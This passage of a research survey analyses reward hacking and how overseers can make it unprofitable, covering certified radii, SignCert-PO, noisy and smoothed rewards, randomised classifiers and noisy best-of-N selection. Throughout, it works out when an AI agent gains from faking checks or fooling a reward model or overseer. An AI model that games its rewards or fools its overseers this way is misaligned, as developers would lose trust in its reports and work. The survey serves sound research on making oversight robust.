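Spam is probably easy to recognise from a tenth of its words because its signs are spread through the whole message, whereas telling a three-star review from a four-star one can depend on a single phrase. When Huang and colleagues raised the minimum deletion rate to 95%, the radius for spam grew to 11.6 words with almost no loss of accuracy. For star ratings, it grew to only 1.4 words and accuracy fell to 48%. A variant that tuned the deletion rate to the length of the text reached 12.4 words on spam, the largest average in their comparison of methods.

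### Why the radii for text are so small

Correctness in mathematics or programming often depends on one symbol, so radii there should be small. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certified a language model's answers to school mathematics problems against an average of 1.16 replaced words, compared with 1.58 for the sentiment of short film reviews and 3.51 for the topics of news stories. Even these figures may overstate the protection, because *CluCERT* first had a language model shorten each text to its most informative words and then certified the shortened version. An edit that changes which words are kept could therefore fall outside the guarantee.

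Chen and colleagues studied detectors that flag harmful requests. They made a million noisy copies of each of 50 requests by replacing tokens at random with probability 0.1. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. They achieved this with a very low threshold, flagging a request if the detector's average score over the noisy copies exceeded 0.000046. In six configurations they rechecked, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero.

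That detail matters for rewards because the gain from gaming depends on the expected score itself. A guarantee that the score will stay above 0.000046 still allows it to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A safety filter may be able to work with a very low threshold, since it only has to detect that some trace of a harmful score remains.

Better mathematics would not enlarge the radius much, because the meaning of a short request depends on very few tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens someone would have to remove from each request before it stopped being harmful. By this estimate, a detector that is always right could have an average radius of at most 2.12. A detector with a larger average radius would keep flagging requests that had become harmless, the kind of error Tramèr and colleagues found.

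Redundancy raises the limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of the largest correct radius rose from 2.12 to 14.60, and the certified radius of a Llama-based detector, with a quarter of the tokens replaced, rose from 1.06 to 6.62. Repetition is an artificial way to spread meaning over more units, but an overseer could aim for the same effect by asking for work whose quality is evident in many places, such as a program with many separately testable functions.

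Even a large radius would not protect against every kind of gaming. A certificate covers the texts within a few edits of a given text, so it could limit the gain from adding a short flattering phrase to an otherwise unchanged answer. But an AI in training can write a completely different answer, and two texts with the same meaning can differ in nearly every word. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

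### Small changes to the reward model

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO (Sign-Certified Policy Optimization), applies a certified radius to the reward model instead of the answer. The sign of an answer's advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. If a tiny change to the reward model would turn a positive advantage negative, the sign is poor evidence, and the answer should have less influence on training.

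Many reward models compute their score in two stages. A large network turns the question and answer into a list of numbers h, called features, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of them with weights w. Under Dr.GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the advantage of an answer is then A = w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. The smallest change in w that flips the sign of A has length

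Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Adding Gaussian noise to w and applying the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives the same radius. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − c/Δ, where Δ is the answer's radius and c is a tolerance. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, but the first lies at distance 2 from the group's average features and the second at distance 6. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.1. With c = 0.15, the first answer gets a weight of 0.5. The second gets −0.5, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. Ono and colleagues set c for each batch so that a fixed share of its answers, between 10% and 50%, had radii below c.

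To measure reward gaming, they let a stronger "gold" model stand in for true human preferences. It labelled pairs of answers, a weaker reward model learned from those labels, and a language model trained against the weaker reward model. The gold model then compared the results with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | Best of three other remedies | SignCert-PO |
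|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings and takes almost no extra computing time. Its largest gain was with Pythia 1B, where a judge from an unrelated model family gave lower percentages but the same ranking. Much of that gain came late in training, as Dr.GRPO fell from a peak of 55.8% to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%.

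The method still needs other safeguards. With a very weak penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the gold model's scores collapsed under SignCert-PO as well. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model's verdicts on the evaluation questions to choose the settings for every method, including their own. A developer without such a reliable judge would have to choose them another way.

It is less clear that SignCert-PO works by detecting gamed answers. Ono and colleagues suggest that such answers often have unusual features, which would give them small radii even when their advantages are large. This happened in a toy problem with eight possible actions, where the two that exploited the reward model scored highest and had small radii. In the summarising runs, however, the answers with the lowest weights were mostly those with advantages close to zero, and their features were not much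 more unusual than those of the other answers. A simplified version that used only the size of the advantage, without the features, still reached 54.3%. Most of the improvement over Dr.GRPO therefore seems to come from giving less weight to answers with advantages close to zero.

SignCert-PO also sets no limit on the gain from gaming. The small changes it considers are errors in the reward model's last layer, which the AI cannot change. A gamed answer that scores far above its group and has ordinary features gets a large radius, so it keeps almost all of its influence on training.

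## When a weaker or noisier reward changes what the agent does

An overseer that caps the gain from every small manipulation at 0.05 has not yet made gaming unprofitable. An agent that maximises its reward will take the 0.05 if it costs nothing. Gaming stops paying only when

cost of gaming > gain from gaming

and smoothing can bring this about only if the cost stays where it is while the gain shrinks. If a developer divides every reward and every penalty by ten, the comparison comes out exactly as before.

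### Costs that smoothing leaves alone

Effort can be such a penalty if the developer deducts reward for the tokens or time the model uses. So can a fixed deduction, as long as the developer sets it separately from the smoothed reward. Many training methods also penalize the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Without any of these, gaming has almost no downside for the model during training. An exploit may be hard to find, but once the model has found it by chance and training has made it more likely, the model can repeat it without penalty.

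The drift charge is the easiest to analyse. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The best policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Take an exploit that the reference model produces once for every thousand honest failures, and suppose that it raises the reward from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, the trained model uses the exploit 96% of the time. If smoothing halves the gain, that falls to 13%.

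So a weaker reward can have a large effect here, but it has the same effect on honest work. A correct solution that the reference model finds just as rarely also drops from 96% to 13%. The developer could have gotten both results by doubling β instead of smoothing.

An agent's own aims can also offset the reward's influence. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the overseer measures. The agent behaves as if it gave a measured aspect the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one the weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the aspect's value to the developer, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is the extent to which behaviour is driven by the reward rather than by an internalised version of the developer's aims. They prove that the resulting division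 of effort is always worse for the developer than the best possible one.

Their paper doesn't discuss smoothing, but its formula shows what a weaker reward would do. If one measured and one unmeasured aspect are equally valuable, and quality grows with the square root of effort, an agent with λ = 0.5 and r = w = 1 puts 80% of its effort into the measured aspect. Cutting r to 0.2 lowers this to 59%, close to the ideal of 50%. With λ = 0.99, the same cut leaves the figure above 99%. A weaker reward therefore helps if the agent already cares about the task, but does very little if it cares almost entirely about the reward. This assumes that λ stays the same when the reward shrinks.

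### Random flips leave the ranking unchanged

Suppose an overseer reaches a pass/fail verdict and then reverses it with probability p, where p is below one half. An answer whose expected reward was r now has an expected reward of

(1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)r

The flips shrink every difference in expected reward by a factor of 1 − 2p but don't change the order of the answers. The same is true of policies, since a policy's expected reward is an average over its answers. If gaming was the best policy before the flips, it still is afterwards.

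Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such noise does in training. They sort answers into good and bad, and define J as the rate at which the overseer accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In an idealised version of GRPO without a drift charge, the share b of bad answers changes over time as

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. The size of J affects only how long this takes. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial noise. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below it.

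If an overseer accepts 40% of honest answers and 90% of gamed ones, J = −0.5. Reversing a quarter of its verdicts changes these rates to 45% and 70%, and J to −0.25. Gamed answers still take over, but more slowly. The delay could matter if training ends early enough, although the same reversals also slow the agent's learning of honest answers wherever the overseer is right.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that under GRPO with a fixed drift penalty, flipped verdicts lead to a strictly lower final success rate than clean ones. This is consistent with the result of Rad and colleagues, whose main analysis left out the penalty.

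The effect of noisy verdicts depends on the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gets a question right 10% of the time and a quarter of the verdicts are flipped. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, the final success rate falls from nearly 100% to about 45% with a penalty weight of 0.5, but stays above 99.9% with a weight of 0.1. The formula applies to any answer that earns the reward, including a gamed one, so a light penalty would do almost nothing to deter gaming.

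El Mansouri and colleagues regard the noise as a defect. They estimate the flip rates and correct for them, so that on average the updates match those from clean rewards. A developer who flipped verdicts on purpose and then applied this correction would restore the full gain from gaming.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any plain rescaling of the rewards. If the overseer multiplies all rewards by s, then

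(sRᵢ − sμ) / (sσ) = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

and the update is the same as before. The cancellation is exact except for a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A drift charge doesn't help either, because the rescaling never reaches the part of the objective that the charge has to outweigh. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, false positives included.

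Random flips don't cancel in this way, because they add variance of their own. Consider a large group in which one answer in eight passes. The table gives the expected gap in advantage between an answer that passed and one that failed:

| Method | Original rewards | All rewards halved | A quarter of verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.02 | 3.02 | 1.08 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To keep a weaker reward weak, a developer therefore has to use a method without the division, such as Dr. GRPO, or add noise to the reward.

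### Paying the average instead of drawing a verdict

The smoothed rule for 100 checks, which slopes gently around 70 passes, gives the full reward with probability 0.31 to a program that passes 66 checks. The overseer could instead give that program 0.31 of the full reward every time. An agent that maximises expected reward would respond to both rules in the same way, because each answer it could give has the same expected reward under both. The effect on this agent's incentives therefore comes entirely from the gentle slope, not the random draw.

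GRPO is an exception because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the programs in a group honestly pass 66 checks and the other half reach 71 by faking five. If the overseer uses the average verdicts as rewards, the programs get 0.31 and 0.55. GRPO turns that gap of 0.24 into an advantage gap of 2, the same as a hard pass mark at 70 would produce. If the overseer draws random verdicts with those averages instead, the expected advantage gap is only about 0.48.

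Randomness is also useful when the outcome can't be divided the way a reward can. For example, a company can't release 31% of a model. Randomness also matters when the agent learns from the verdict, because the agent can work out how many checks passed from a reward of exactly 0.55 but learns much less from a single pass or fail.

A risk-averse agent would also respond to randomness, and the argument for exploiting this is old. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended that civil service candidates not know which parts of the syllabus the examiners would test, so that they would study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine this idea with an agent who works on two tasks, one of which takes λ times as much effort as the other. Only the agent knows which is which. The employer wants balanced effort and announces that a coin flip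 will decide which task earns the higher rate of pay.

A risk-averse agent hedges against the coin flip by working on both tasks. With λ = 1.2, a pay rate of 1 for the chosen task and nothing for the other, Ederer and colleagues' formulas give an effort of 0.31 on the easier task and 0.12 on the harder one when the agent's coefficient of risk aversion is 1. At a coefficient of 2, the efforts are 0.26 and 0.17. Below about 0.4, the agent ignores the harder task, just as it would if both tasks openly paid the same. They also prove that when risk aversion is too weak to make the agent work on both tasks, some transparent contract serves the employer better than the coin flip.

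There is little reason to expect an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning to hedge, since the training pushes towards a higher average reward however much the reward varies. Ederer and colleagues point out that when results are pass/fail and effort changes only the probability of success, randomising between the tasks gives even a risk-averse agent no reason to balance them.

### Smoothing spreads the gain

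It is no accident that five fakes gain about the same on average under the smoothed rule for 100 checks as under a hard mark. Let R(s) be the expected reward for s passes out of N, and add up the gain from k fakes over every possible starting score:

Σ [R(s + k) − R(s)] = (sum of the k highest rewards) − (sum of the k lowest rewards)

The sum on the left runs from s = 0 to N − k. The rewards for scores between the k best and the k worst each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Any rule that gives nearly 1 for the k best scores and nearly 0 for the k worst therefore has a total gain of about k, however it rewards the scores in between. For five fakes, the total is 5 under the hard mark and 4.98 under the smoothed rule. The designer can lower the total only by narrowing the gap between the rewards for the best and worst scores, which makes good work worth less too.

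In practice, smoothing can lower or raise the average gain from gaming the reward, depending on how honest programs usually score.

How many agents have a reason to game then depends on the cost. Suppose one trick fakes five checks at once, for a fixed cost measured in the same units as the reward:

| Cost of the trick | Starting scores where it pays, hard mark at 70 | Starting scores where it pays, smoothed rule |
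|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 46 |
| 0 | 5 | 96 |

When the penalty for gaming is above about 0.245, the smoothed rule deters every agent. Below that, it gives far more agents a reason to use the trick than the hard mark did, though each gains less. The bottom row represents a training run with no such penalty.

Smoothing compares better with the hard mark if the agent gives up a fixed amount of reward for each fake and can make as many fakes as it likes. The result then depends on the steepest slope of the reward. One more pass adds at most 0.05 to the smoothed reward, so an agent that gives up more than 0.05 per fake never gains by gaming, whatever its starting score. Under the hard mark, an agent that gives up 0.06 per fake still gains from 16 starting scores. At 0.04 per fake, gaming is worthwhile from 15 starting scores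 under the smoothed rule and 24 under the hard mark. The smoothed rule does worse only when the agent gives up very little per fake. At 0.01, gaming is worthwhile from 84 starting scores under the smoothed rule and 70 under the hard mark.

### Rules that leave nobody a reason to cheat

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can alter their data at a cost, such as loan applicants or students who cram for an admissions test. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, allow the decision to be random and state the cost condition in general form. If f(x) is the probability of accepting someone with score x, and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′, nobody has a reason to move as long as

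f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′)

for every pair of scores.

In the simplest example, half the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the rest are unqualified and have a score of 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the rule accepts only applicants with a 2, every unqualified applicant moves up and is accepted, so half the decisions are wrong. No other deterministic rule does better. If the rule instead accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, unqualified applicants gain nothing overall by moving up, and 75% of the decisions are right.

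Braverman and Garg also consider a measure that subtracts the effort qualified people spend altering their scores from accuracy. They prove that, by this measure, some rule under which nobody alters their score is always at least as good as any other rule.

Raising the pass mark is often an alternative. In another of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, people with 50 or more are qualified, and each point someone adds to their score cancels a third of the benefit of acceptance. A hard mark at 52 is perfectly accurate, because unqualified people gain nothing by reaching it, while qualified people at 50 and 51 still benefit from raising their scores to 52. Requiring qualified people to raise their scores is a serious flaw for an overseer, because a program that honestly meets the standard would have to fake a few checks to get its reward, and training would teach the model to fake them.

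A decision-maker who commits to a random rule may later have a reason to abandon it. Once nobody is cheating, the scores are honest, and a hard cutoff would be more accurate. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that beats the best deterministic one has this problem. A developer can keep the commitment more easily than a university can, by writing the smoothed rule into the training code. But switching to a hard cutoff late in training, when the model looks honest, would bring back the incentive to cheat.

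As a remedy, Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the scores, so that the chance of acceptance rises gradually even with a hard pass mark. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the steepest slope is about 0.4/σ, so if the agent loses 0.05 for each fake, a standard deviation of eight checks is enough to deter everyone. The noise has to match the way of cheating with the smallest loss, and they assume the designer knows how much the agent loses by cheating. Their model also has only one score per person, whereas an AI may have many exploits, some of which involve no loss.

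### Mixing different overseers

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, replace the single score with an announced set of classifiers, from which the decision-maker draws one at random for each decision. Suppose that fooling either of two overseers takes effort equivalent to 0.6 units of reward, and fooling both takes 1.2. If the same overseer always judges, fooling it gains the agent 1, which is worth the effort. If each overseer is equally likely to judge, fooling one gains only 0.5 on average and fooling both gains 1, so neither is worth the effort. But if a single trick that takes 0.6 fools both, the random draw offers no protection.

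Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about card fraud, credit risk and house prices. At the level of gaming difficulty that favoured them most, the mixtures were more accurate than the best single tree by 13, 8 and 15 percentage points. The advantage appeared only when gaming was moderately difficult. Nobody gamed when it was very hard, and when it was very easy everyone did, so accuracy fell to chance for both the mixtures and the single tree. Adding more than two trees helped little. Since the agents in this model care only about their expected result, an overseer that can give partial rewards could instead give each agent a reward equal to the fraction of classifiers that accept it.

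They also compared announcing a mixture of trees with hiding which single tree was in use. At first, hiding the tree worked at least as well. In the fraud data, however, the hidden tree lost its advantage within 100 decisions once agents shared what they had seen, even though 5% of their reports were wrong. A model in training receives far more verdicts than that, so keeping a fixed overseer secret probably wouldn't help for long.

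### Using a score less than it seems to deserve

The models so far ask whether anyone cheats. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, assume that people will, and ask how heavily a decision should then rely on the data. Each agent has a true quality η and an ability to game γ, and produces the score

x = η + mβγ

where β is the weight that the decision gives to the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. The more the score counts, the more it reflects gaming ability. In the case where η and γ are uncorrelated, both have variance 1 and m = 1, the average squared error of the decision is (1 − β)² + β⁴, provided that the designer corrects for the average amount of gaming.

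A designer who ignores gaming sets β = 1 and gets an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. One who keeps re-estimating β as agents adapt ends up at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best choice is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. The designer has to commit to that value, because once agents have adapted to it, re-estimating β from the data would give 0.74. In this example, most of the improvement comes from taking gaming into account at all, and deliberately underweighting the score adds a little more.

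The result depends on agents differing in their ability to game. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount. The result also assumes that the designer wants only to measure quality. Frankel and Kartik note that the conclusion can reverse if the designer also wants agents to achieve higher scores. A training reward is meant to make the model try harder, and flattening it weakens that incentive along with the incentive to game.

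## Choosing among candidate answers with noisy scores

An overseer can also use its scores to choose among several answers to the same question. In best-of-N sampling, the most common method, a model writes N candidate answers, a reward model scores them, and the overseer returns the highest-scoring one. Soft selection instead picks an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury, August 2026) tested a version of soft selection that uses privacy noise, although the model that wrote the candidates had no reason to cheat.

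### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

An answer can get the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the second case to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

Suppose one answer in five is right and scores 1. One in a thousand is wrong but scores 1.5 because it contains a phrase that the reward model overrates. The rest are wrong and score 0.

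| Number of candidates | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 16 | 96% |
| 256 | 77% |
| 1,024 | 36% |
| 4,096 | 2% |

Choosing among a few candidates helps a lot because right answers are common. Among thousands of candidates, at least one almost always contains the phrase, and a candidate that contains it is chosen.

### Adding noise to the scores

Jain and colleagues' method PrivBoN (Private Best-of-N) adds a random number to each score and then takes the top one. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, whose spread is set by a scale σ. By a well-known identity, this is the exponential mechanism with σ = 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the scores' sensitivity to one person's training data. A candidate's odds of selection are proportional to exp(r/σ), where r is its score before the noise. As the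 number of candidates grows, PrivBoN approaches the best policy under a drift penalty of weight σ, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/σ) and rescales the results. It does this without changing the model that writes the candidates. With very many candidates, the example comes out like this:

| Noise scale σ | Right answer | Ordinary wrong answer | Answer with the phrase |
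|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 59% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

The noise helps because it makes rarer kinds of answer less likely to be chosen. Right answers are 200 times as common as answers with the phrase, so answers with the phrase must score σ · ln 200, or 5.3σ, higher for one of them to be as likely to be chosen as a right answer. They score only 0.5 higher, which is far below the 1.06 needed at σ = 0.2 and just below the 0.53 needed at σ = 0.1.

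Gaussian noise would not work in the same way. As the number of candidates grows, the score lead a rare answer needs to be chosen shrinks towards zero, so the method approaches plain best-of-N, as Jain and colleagues point out.

### How much noise is best

The regret of a selection method is the average true quality of some better policy's answers minus that of the answers it selects. Let δ be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's answers. Let C measure how hard the better policy's answers are to find among the base model's. If the better policy always answers correctly and one base answer in five is right, C is 5. Jain and colleagues prove that with enough candidates the regret of PrivBoN is at most about

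σC + δ²/σ + δ√C

The σC term is the loss from using the scores too little, and δ²/σ is the loss from trusting their errors. The two are equal at σ = δ/√C, which gives a total of 3δ√C.

In the paper's example, δ = 0.35, C = 2 and Δ = 0.1. The best noise scale is then about 0.25, which corresponds to ε of about 0.8. Jain and colleagues call privacy "free" for any ε above this threshold, because privacy then requires no more noise than good selection does. But an overseer that adds only the noise privacy requires will do worse above the threshold:

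| ε | Noise privacy requires | σC | δ²/σ | δ√C | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.45 | 0.49 | 3.04 |

So the overseer should keep σ at 0.25 even if a privacy guarantee of ε = 4 would satisfy everyone.

The paper also bounds the hacking gap, the average amount by which the reward model overrates the selected answer. In its proposition, best-of-N's gap grows without limit as δ/log n, where n is the number of candidates. This must be a misprint, since δ/log n shrinks as n grows, and the proof in the appendix gives δ√(log n). If all candidates are equally good and δ = 0.35, best-of-N's gap grows slowly, from about 0.88 with 100 candidates to 1.35 with 10,000. PrivBoN's gap levels off at δ²/σ, or 0.49 for σ = 0.25.

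### Bell-shaped errors and rare exploits

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that every selection method has regret of at least δ√C/4 on some problem, provided that C can be 16 or more. PrivBoN's bound has the same form and is twelve times as large. The paper also shows that best-of-N's loss from errors can grow with the square root of the number of candidates. Even with the ideal number, its worst-case regret shrinks only as δ^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error δ by a factor of 1,000 reduces that regret by a factor of 100.

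PrivBoN's bound assumes that the reward model's errors are Gaussian, and its proof also requires them to be unrelated to true quality. Rare exploits break the Gaussian assumption. In the example with the phrase, the reward model is wrong about only one answer in a thousand, so δ is 0.047 and the formula gives σ = 0.02. With that little noise, PrivBoN would return the phrase almost every time. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a policy under a KL penalty can fail to achieve the best possible regret, whatever the penalty's weight.

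Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, uses gentler odds. It sets a cutoff λ and gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where β controls how cautious the selection is, and λ is chosen so that the weights average 1 over the base model's answers. The method then draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. An answer twice as far above the cutoff is only twice as likely to be accepted, whereas PrivBoN's odds grow exponentially. With β = 0.02 in the example, the result is right 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible regret without assuming Gaussian errors, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows.

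Jain and colleagues' second method, PrivITP, makes this private by adding Gaussian noise to the cutoff and the scores. The developer can then set β to control reward hacking and use the noise only for privacy, although the noise still adds to the regret. The privacy loss from a question depends on how many answers the method checks before accepting one, which is usually few if the reward model is informative.

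### Results on mathematics and science questions

Jain and colleagues tried the methods with three small base models and four reward models. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. All have known answers, so true quality was simply whether an answer was correct. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from the base model, for some of the combinations with 4,096 candidates:

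| Base model | Questions | Reward model | Best-of-N | PrivBoN | PrivITP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | OASST | −5.18 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | MMLU | Llama | −12.74 | 1.88 | 2.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | MMLU | Armo | 8.40 | 3.37 | 5.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | Llama | 16.70 | 21.46 | 25.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | Llama | 20.48 | 7.53 | 14.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | Armo | 23.18 | 1.12 | 2.49 |

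Best-of-N did worse than the base model in ten of the 36 combinations, and PrivBoN did better than the base model in all ten. In the other 26, PrivBoN beat best-of-N only five times. The noise thus protected against a misleading reward model, but it sometimes removed most of the benefit of selection. It's hard to tell in advance when that tradeoff is worthwhile. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models, but best-of-N did worst with the Llama reward model, which Jain and colleagues count among the stronger ones. PrivITP was more accurate than PrivBoN in 35 of the 36 combinations.

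The comparison is somewhat unfair to best-of-N. Jain and colleagues chose the noise scale by trying several values on held-out questions, while best-of-N had to use all 4,096 candidates, even where its accuracy peaked with far fewer. In the example with the phrase, plain best-of-16 is right 96% of the time, which is better than any noise scale in the table. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison, with 8,192 candidates for best-of-N and a tuned β for their own method, InferenceTimePessimism. For Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.61% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.87%, but many of the differences for other combinations of model, task and reward model were not statistically significant.

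On open-ended requests, Jain and colleagues found no reward hacking with up to 4,096 candidates. The private methods' win rate on these requests was about two or three percentage points lower than best-of-N's, a difference within the margin of error.

### Labellers are protected, but not the overseer

These methods define privacy in terms of one person's preference data, so ε limits a labeller's influence but not what an AI gains from a flaw in the reward model. For example, with σ = 0.25, a phrase that adds 1 to an answer's score multiplies its odds of being selected by e⁴, or about 55.

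The candidates also came from fixed models that nobody was training against the reward model. This matters because soft selection protects only against rare exploits. If the base model used the phrase in 10% of its answers instead of 0.1%, the share of right answers at σ = 0.2 would drop from 92% to 14%.

Training could make the phrase that common. Suppose a developer trains the model to imitate the selected answers, then selects again from the new model's answers. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/σ), so k rounds with noise scale σ have the same effect as one round with σ/k. Two rounds at 0.2 are equivalent to one at 0.1 and lower the share of right answers to 57%. Four rounds lower it to 1%. Noise that is safe for a single selection may therefore be far too weak for a training loop, unless the developer keeps pulling the model back towards the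 original.

### Tuning soft selection

Khalaf and colleagues studied the same selection rule as PrivBoN, without the privacy, and asked how to find the best setting. They prove a theorem that true quality has at most one peak or one trough as selection becomes more aggressive. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, because best-of-N can have several peaks if quality rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases. The theorem does hold when quality rises with the score and then falls, as in the example with the phrase.

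HedgeTune looks for the level of selection at which true quality peaks. For soft selection, it finds the noise scale at which score and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected answers. If the correlation is still positive, more aggressive selection would help, and if it is negative, selection has gone too far. The procedure needs true quality ratings only once, for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge.

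In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the scores so that the top few percent were misleading. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, with about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% higher quality than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning the noise avoided the decline in quality. Some of these reward models consistently preferred worse answers, and for those, the best setting was to ignore the scores.

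An overseer can also limit reward hacking without adding noise. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reduces it by tuning the weights of several reward models in a combined score. In its analysis, diversity among the models helps, which fits the problem of judges that all make the same mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the selected answer wins a comparison, rather than by its average quality. By that measure, a simple variant of best-of-N eliminates reward hacking and is statistically optimal, while some earlier methods fall short. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on how the overseer measures success.

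### When a few scores are enormous

A KL penalty fails completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, and so PrivBoN does too. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no better than it.

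The trick is to give an extreme answer very rarely. A policy that gives answers scoring above t with probability c/t raises its average score by about c or more, and the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, gaining 10 points this way requires a KL divergence of 0.15 at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. If the chance is e^(−t), the required divergence stays close to 10 however large t is. PrivBoN has the same weakness. The largest noise value among n candidates grows like σ · ln n, but the highest of n heavy-tailed scores grows faster, so with enough candidates PrivBoN picks the highest-scoring one whatever the noise scale σ.

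InferenceTimePessimism handles extreme scores better than PrivBoN. If the phrase in the earlier example scored 10 instead of 1.5, PrivBoN would be right at most 26% of the time with many candidates, at any noise level. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.14 would still be right 93% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy tails and found mostly light ones. They also searched for short texts with very high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward text 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. In their theory, light tails are enough for good results if errors are unrelated to true quality, but they doubt that errors meet this condition in practice. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate how heavy the tail of the scores is and adjust how cautiously they select an answer to match. This worked better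 than a fixed level of caution across mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

### Rewards that level off

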